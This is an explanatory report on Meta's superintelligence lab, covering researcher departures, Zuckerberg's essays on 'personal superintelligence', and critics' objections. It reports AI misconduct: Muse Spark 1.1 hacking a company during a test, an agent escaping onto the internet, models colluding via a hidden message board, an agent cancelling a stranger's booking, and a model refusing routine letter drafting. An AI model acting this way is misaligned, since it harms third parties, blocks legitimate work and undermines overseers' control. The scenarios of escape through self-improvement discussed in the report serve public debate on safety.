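Luke Metz, another founder of Thinking Machines Lab, joined MSL in August 2026 and began reporting to Wang, according to a source cited in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026). He had left OpenAI for Thinking Machines Lab in 2024 and returned to OpenAI early in 2026.

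Yu left the same month. In a public post on 14 August, he announced that he was starting a company to work on something he described as vital to humanity's future and explored by few people, but he did not say what it was. 凤凰网 credits him with helping to set up TBD Lab and says that he focused on multimodal work there. The article's headline puts his pay at 700 million yuan, about $100 million, but the text says only that he very likely received that much. It adds that Pang had also left. The reports that name Verma, Knight, Agarwal, Pang and Tulloch do not mention a departure by anyone else on the memo's list, though other departures may have gone unreported.

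Tulloch told colleagues on 9 September 2026 that he was leaving Meta after eleven months. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that he had waited until the company launched its Muse agent the day before, though its source did not make clear why he was leaving. Meta declined to comment, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in *Meta 明星 AI 研究员安德鲁 · 塔洛克宣布离职* (杨, 2026). The *Journal* later reported that he was joining Anthropic, but neither company had confirmed this when TNW published *Andrew Tulloch, Meta’s star AI recruit, is leaving*. TNW had reported that Anthropic was by then paying the highest salaries in the industry. If so, Meta could no longer count on outbidding the rival it most needed to catch. Meta's arrangement with the AI safety company Virtue AI had also ended by October, according to *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026).

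### What the hiring bought

This turnover looks less dramatic when compared with the rest of the industry. TNW cites retention rates of 67% for researchers at OpenAI and 78% at Google DeepMind, so both labs lose a substantial share of their staff. The comparison is rough because TNW gives no period for the rates, but one known departure among eleven people in fourteen months is not high. The famous cases give a worse impression because they are widely known and because the enormous reported pay made people expect loyalty.

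Departures are a poor measure of whether the recruitment worked, because a researcher who stays for a year can leave behind code, training methods and colleagues who know how to use them. Yu's team had released Muse Spark and models for generating images and video before he left. The first version of Muse Spark could reason and handle images, which fits the skills of the people Zuckerberg had hired. Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026) called it Meta's most credible model yet, but also described early research problems and criticism of Wang's inexperience.

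The hiring may also have led some of Meta's existing staff to leave. After his own departure, LeCun predicted that "a lot of people who haven't yet left will leave", and he recruited the founding team of his new company almost entirely from Meta's AI research organisation, according to TNW. Meta can make further large offers to replace some of those who leave, but newcomers need time to learn how a lab works.

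On balance, the recruitment looks like a success for Meta. Just over nine months after the memo, Meta had a competitive reasoning model, which the people who built Llama 4 probably could not have produced alone. But the recruits arrived together with a new leader, a fresh start on the models and far more computing power, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the recruits. The pay offers brought in experienced people quickly and kept most of the known recruits for at least one generation of models, though Yu and Tulloch left before Muse Wonder was released.

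## Personal superintelligence and the July 2025 essay

In Meta's public essay *Personal Superintelligence*, dated 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg explained what the memo meant by "personal superintelligence for everyone". Each person would have a superintelligent AI that knew them deeply and worked towards goals they had chosen. The essay is about 600 words long, even shorter than the memo.

### The argument and its gaps

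Zuckerberg opened by claiming, as he also did to investors that day, that Meta's AI systems had begun to improve themselves, and concluded that superintelligence was now in sight. He wrote that what people should direct superintelligence towards was still an open question, and drew his answer from history. Two hundred years ago, 90% of people farmed to survive. Technology gradually freed most of them for other things, and he argued that the progress that followed came from individuals pursuing their own aims. He therefore thought everyone should have a superintelligence of their own, to help them create things, have adventures and "be a better friend". People would use it mainly through devices such as glasses, which would give the AI context by capturing what the wearer sees and hears.

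Zuckerberg gave no example of the self-improvement and no measure of its speed, so outsiders could not check the first step of his argument. The next step assumes that people will direct superintelligence. AGI Friday's *Zuckerberg's Meta Confusion* argues that he should also have asked whether they will be able to.

Zuckerberg's farming example works against the conclusion he drew from it, because tractors freed farm workers by doing the farm work. The journalist Shakeel Hashim, in a response to the essay collected in the AI blogger Zvi's *AI #127*, pointed out that earlier technology gave people time for creativity because they had used it to automate work.

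Other critics thought the goal was too small. Goldman (2025) wrote in *Mark Zuckerberg is pouring billions of dollars into AI ‘superintelligence’* that Sam Altman talks about rearchitecting society and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants to unlock the secrets of the universe, while Zuckerberg "just wants you to make better Reels", the short videos on Instagram. Zuckerberg did predict faster progress for humanity, but he called personal empowerment "perhaps even more important", so Goldman is right about his priorities. He spoke more bluntly about the glasses on the investor call, saying that people without them may one day be at a "pretty significant cognitive disadvantage" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). That prediction is hard to reconcile with the company's promise to empower everyone.

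Dave Karpf, who researches digital politics at George Washington University, thought Zuckerberg's essay contained hardly any argument to attack. In *Mark Zuckerberg is Out of Ideas*, Karpf (2025) called superintelligence "just a rebrand" of AGI, just as Apple renamed the metaverse "spatial computing". This is only half right, because the two terms usually refer to different levels of ability, but Zuckerberg gave no test for telling which one Meta had built. Karpf makes a better point about motive, which is that Meta knows far more about people's behaviour than OpenAI or Anthropic does, so it gains if the future of AI depends on personalisation. Meta has historically used such knowledge to keep people clicking, whether or not that is good for them.

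In an interview with David Senra that Huxiu translated, Wang later confirmed the commercial logic in kinder terms. He argued that AI would take over much of what people have to do, leaving them free for what they want to do. Many people already spend their free time on Meta's apps, which reach 3.5 billion people a day, so he reasoned that consumer AI was the field where Meta was most likely to succeed.

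Neil Chilson defended the essay by comparing personal superintelligence to the Young Lady's Illustrated Primer, a book in a Neal Stephenson novel that teaches its owner whatever she needs. He found the vision exciting because he thought the most interesting things would come from the technology's users, not from Zuckerberg. Zvi replied that this describes a very good tool, whereas a real superintelligence would do the interesting things itself.

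### Rivals and the "dole"

In the essay, Zuckerberg contrasted Meta with unnamed "others in the industry". He wrote that they wanted superintelligence "directed centrally towards automating all valuable work", after which humanity would live "on a dole of its output".

This is partly true. Wang told Senra that early in 2026 much of the industry saw coding agents, which automate programming, as the only product that mattered. Altman's 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything* proposed something like a dole, paid to every adult citizen and funded by taxes on companies and land.

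But "centrally" is unfair, because Google's Gemini app had 450 million monthly users when the essay came out, according to Zvi, and each of them could use it for their own purposes. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared Zuckerberg's promise to OpenAI's earlier promise to build AGI only to complement people. In August 2026 Altman wrote that OpenAI did not want to keep powerful models to "a chosen few", as quoted in Zvi's *AI #181*. Zuckerberg's warning about what would happen if others led was not new either. According to Zvi, OpenAI's founders wanted to stop DeepMind, and Anthropic's wanted to stop OpenAI.

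The main objection from writers on AI safety is that Meta's intentions would hardly matter. If everyone has a superintelligence, so does every employer. Transformer's *Does Zuck believe in superintelligence?* quotes a post in which Adler wrote that employers "will personally choose to automate others' work, if they can". Meta could forbid such uses, but Adler expected customers to move to a company that allowed them. Transformer adds that the "abundance" Zuckerberg predicted would have to come from automated work. Max Kesin, who works on machine learning at Meta, told Transformer that Zuckerberg was "more interesting/thoughtful internally", though this doesn't address Adler's objection even if it is true.

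Zuckerberg gave a proper answer a year later, in the long essay of August 2026. He argued that computing power will always be finite, so using it to automate a job means not using it for something else. If people can use AI to invent very valuable things, he reasoned, they will use computing power for that rather than to automate existing jobs. This can work only if inventors bid the price of computing power so high that replacing a worker costs more than paying one. For office tasks that a cheap model can do, the price would have to rise a long way. He also proposed selling extra computing power by auction. An employer who expects to save a salary could outbid most people who want help with a hobby, so the auction might favour job automation, the use he hoped to avoid.

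### Care over open models

The July essay also addressed two subjects missing from the memo, safety and open source. Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns", without saying what they were, and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". That month, Meta refused outright to sign the European Union's code of practice for AI, which the leading labs had agreed to sign, according to Zvi.

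Reporters paid more attention to the remark on open source. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to*, compared it with Zuckerberg's 2024 statement that open source "is necessary for a positive AI future", and took the change as a sign that Meta might scale back its open releases. Zuckerberg had allowed for such a change in 2024, when he also said that a large jump in capability might make a model unsafe to release. His commercial reasoning has changed as well. In 2024 he could say that giving Llama away cost Meta nothing because the company did not sell access to its models, but by October 2026 it was charging developers for Muse Wonder.

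After that, Meta kept its first Muse models closed. On 10 August 2026, it released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a personal computer, and promised those of the mid-level Muse Spark 1.2 in the coming weeks, as Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported. It has not released the weights of its best model, Muse Wonder. Zvi took the August releases largely as an admission that the models were not at the frontier. They also fit the caution in the July essay, if Meta thinks that only its strongest models are dangerous.

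Zuckerberg's safety case for openness relies on a comparison with open-source software, which he thinks is more secure because more people can find and fix its flaws. The comparison is weak because a programmer can read software, find the faulty line and correct it for everyone, but nobody can read the billions of numbers in a model's weights this way. Meta also cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

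### A balance of power

Zuckerberg discussed safety, which the memo had not mentioned, at greater length in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published on 10 August 2026. The essay is about 6,500 words long and expands an opinion piece he had published in the *Wall Street Journal* the month before, according to Pixel Envy's *Annotating Mark Zuckerberg’s Latest Thought Leadership Essay*. He listed risks including cyberattacks, biological weapons and the loss of human control over AI, and argued that most of them depend on who holds power.

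Zuckerberg wrote that people's values conflict, so no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone. He argued that safety should come from very many agents, each serving a different person or business and keeping the others in check. In his example, someone with the only superintelligent lawyer could win in court even when in the wrong, but trials would be fairer than they are now if everyone had one. He applied the same reasoning to cybersecurity, where he expects widely available AI to find and repair more weaknesses than attackers can exploit.

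The examples are well chosen because in both cases each side can answer the other, but some attacks are much easier to carry out than to recover from. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* notes that Zuckerberg never explains how the balance would deal with an engineered pandemic, where there might be no second chance. Zuckerberg's proposal for biological risk was to control dangerous materials, speed up the approval of new medicines and change course if harmful cases appear. The columnist, Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, also objected that Zuckerberg had redefined safety as a question of who has AI and set aside whether anyone can control it.

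Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agreed with Zuckerberg about open source but said that only Meta would benefit if everyone used systems Meta designed (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). This is also a problem for the safety argument, because a billion agents running on copies of one model are likely to share its faults and so would be poor checks on one another. Zuckerberg partly accepted this when he wrote that several frontier labs with different values would strengthen the balance.

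He also redefined alignment, writing that Meta would align each agent with its user's goals, within legal and safety limits. Most labs, he wrote, use alignment to impose a central set of values, and he complained that a rival's model had refused to help draft a letter to a school's prospective parents because it considered standardised testing unethical. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* objects that he did not consider people who would use their agents to do harm or people who do not want an agent.

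It is also unclear whether Meta could afford to serve only the user. The essay never uses the word "advertising", as PPC Land notes, although Meta had earned $59.36 billion from advertising in a single quarter. Zuckerberg's own agent plans recipes for him and his daughter and orders the ingredients. An advertiser would pay to influence that order, and he did not explain how Meta would prevent this. The Next Web's *Mark Zuckerberg's 'personal superintelligence' pitch lands as a Rorschach test* raises doubts about Meta's record on privacy. Zuckerberg promised a private mode in which even Meta could not see a user's information, which would answer some of those doubts, but an agent can steer its user towards a product without revealing anything to Meta.

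### Would wide use prove alignment?

Zuckerberg argued that people will not trust an agent with sensitive tasks if it acts against their interests. He concluded that if billions of people use and scrutinise personal superintelligence, "we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests".

Meta's own experience gives this some support, since users can evidently notice bad behaviour and leave. The Muse agent grew out of Wang's and Friedman's enthusiasm in early 2026 for OpenClaw, an earlier personal agent. Wang told Senra that many people gave up on such agents because they were unreliable, so Meta listed more than 100 abilities and held back the Muse agent until a model met the minimum standard on every one.

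But the same story shows that people can trust an agent before it is reliable. Wang said that Friedman trusted OpenClaw completely, and even let it check through a camera whether he was drinking enough water, although such agents then failed more often than they worked. Zvi adds that people have long used obviously misaligned models that write better code. Billions of people use Facebook and Instagram, but few of Meta's critics would take that as proof that the apps serve their users' interests.

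Users can also judge only what they see. An agent might behave well in a million ordinary tasks and badly in a rare one where the stakes are high, and a system much cleverer than its user would be better at hiding this. One user's satisfaction does not protect other people either. In August 2026 an Australian asked an agent to move him up the waiting list for a gym class, and it cancelled the booking of the person in first place. It could not undo this when he asked. If billions of people have to adopt the agents before anyone knows whether they are aligned, they will already be exposed to the danger by the time anyone finds out.

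### Could the balance survive self-improvement?

Zuckerberg himself raised the hardest problem for his theory. Once AI systems can improve themselves, any lab that doesn't give them substantial computing power to do so will fall behind. Such a system might get 100 times or more as much intelligence out of each gigawatt. He conceded that a system with a fraction of the world's computing power could become more powerful than everyone else combined.

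Suppose a system controls a share *s* of the world's computing power and makes it *k* times as efficient, while everyone else's efficiency stays the same. Its effective computing power is *ks* and everyone else's is 1 − *s*, so it exceeds the rest of the world combined once *s* is greater than 1/(*k* + 1). For a hundredfold gain, that threshold is just under 1%.

His remedy was for Meta and like-minded companies to build enough computing power to stay competitive in self-improvement while committing "the significant majority" of it to people's goals. By the same arithmetic, a system with 10% of the world's computing power and a hundredfold gain would have about eleven times the effective power of the remaining 90%. The majority share therefore protects people only if their agents receive the same gains almost at once. Zuckerberg supported his case by writing that companies copy innovations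 within months, but he also called a two-month lead "incredibly valuable". If AI begins to improve quickly, a two-month delay could be too long for the majority share to protect people.

He also considered that several labs might reach self-improvement together and their systems might check one another, but he doubted anyone could count on those systems to be benevolent. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation asked why a balance would help if superintelligences worked together against people's wishes. The question was topical because, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had just found that some of its models had been helping each other through an internal message board without the company's knowledge.

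Zvi thinks people would lose control even if the balance held and every agent were obedient. People who let their AI decide without them would outcompete those who insisted on deciding for themselves. Each person would then have a reason to hand over more decisions, until nobody was really in charge. Zuckerberg's essay does not answer this objection, and keeping the agents equal makes the problem worse, because people could then gain an advantage only by interfering less with their own agents.

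### The hacking incident and Meta's safeguards

Five days before the August essay, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test. The model was Muse Spark 1.1, according to a letter to Zuckerberg from US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026). An outside testing company, Irregular, had accidentally given it access to the internet. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the incident to a configuration error and notes similar incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI.

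The incident is weaker evidence of lost control than OpenAI's case, in which an agent found its own way onto the internet, because this model did not break out of a sealed environment. But it did attack a real company on its own, and the people running the test failed to prevent it. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety non-profit, cited the recent incidents in response to Zuckerberg's essay. He asked what made Meta think that it or anyone "could control something exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable", and called for governments to pause advanced AI and develop controllable tools instead. Zuckerberg's theory does not directly address his question, because it explains how agents might restrain each other and assumes that each will obey its user.

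The essay's most concrete safeguard is that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them. Zuckerberg's reason was that neither he nor anyone else should decide alone whether to release superintelligence. The safeguard goes further than anything in the memo or the July essay, although Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes that elect Meta's directors. The criteria also cover only releases, whereas the hacking happened during a test. Blunt Rochester asked about earlier stages, including how Meta contains models and who may authorise weaker safeguards during evaluation.

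Meta had tried to strengthen its safety staff in June by hiring employees of Virtue AI, a start-up that had worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government's standards institute. Four months later it let them go. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, told Gold that the arrangement "didn't work out as planned" because working styles clashed, and said MSL was still focused on safety and alignment. His explanation may well be true, but Meta lost specialists it had chosen for this work less than two months after the essay.

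### Wang against a "handover"

On 22 November 2026 Wang wrote on X that "superintelligence is arriving", just after Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. Wang concluded that models would clearly become intelligent enough to automate all of AI research. Wang found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", or of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people in every field. Wang also criticised others in the industry for treating superintelligence as inevitable and asking only how to build it safely. Wang wrote that "there is much more at stake" and that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI (IANS, *'Handover of society' to AI is risky as superintelligence is arriving*, 2026).

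The post had more than eight million views within half a day, Lichtenberg reports. Jon Favreau, once Barack Obama's chief speechwriter, called it "madness", with an expletive, and wanted elected officials to stop the labs. The conservative commentator Megyn Kelly asked how many more such warnings people needed. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, describes similar reactions from others. The journalist Jemele Hill compared the moment to a disaster film in which a scientist warns of a meteor and everyone keeps writing grocery lists.

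Wang replied that the path was not inevitable, citing Meta's months-long delay of its Muse model and Zuckerberg's request that every lab devote the vast majority of its computing power to serving people. That request would limit the share of computing power used for self-improvement, but Zuckerberg gave no figure and was not calling for a ban. In the August essay, he wanted Meta to do enough self-improvement to remain competitive.

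Wang's hope that people would gain "greater agency and empowerment" comes almost word for word from the July essay. The doubt about controlling a vastly superior AI is harder to reconcile with the memo. Zuckerberg had told investors in July 2025 that superintelligence surpasses human intelligence in every way, and Meta still planned to give one to everybody. The two positions are consistent only if personal superintelligence stays weak enough for its owner to control, which would make it closer to the very good assistant that critics said the July essay described. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, responded to the post by calling for a ban on superintelligence, which would include the personal kind.
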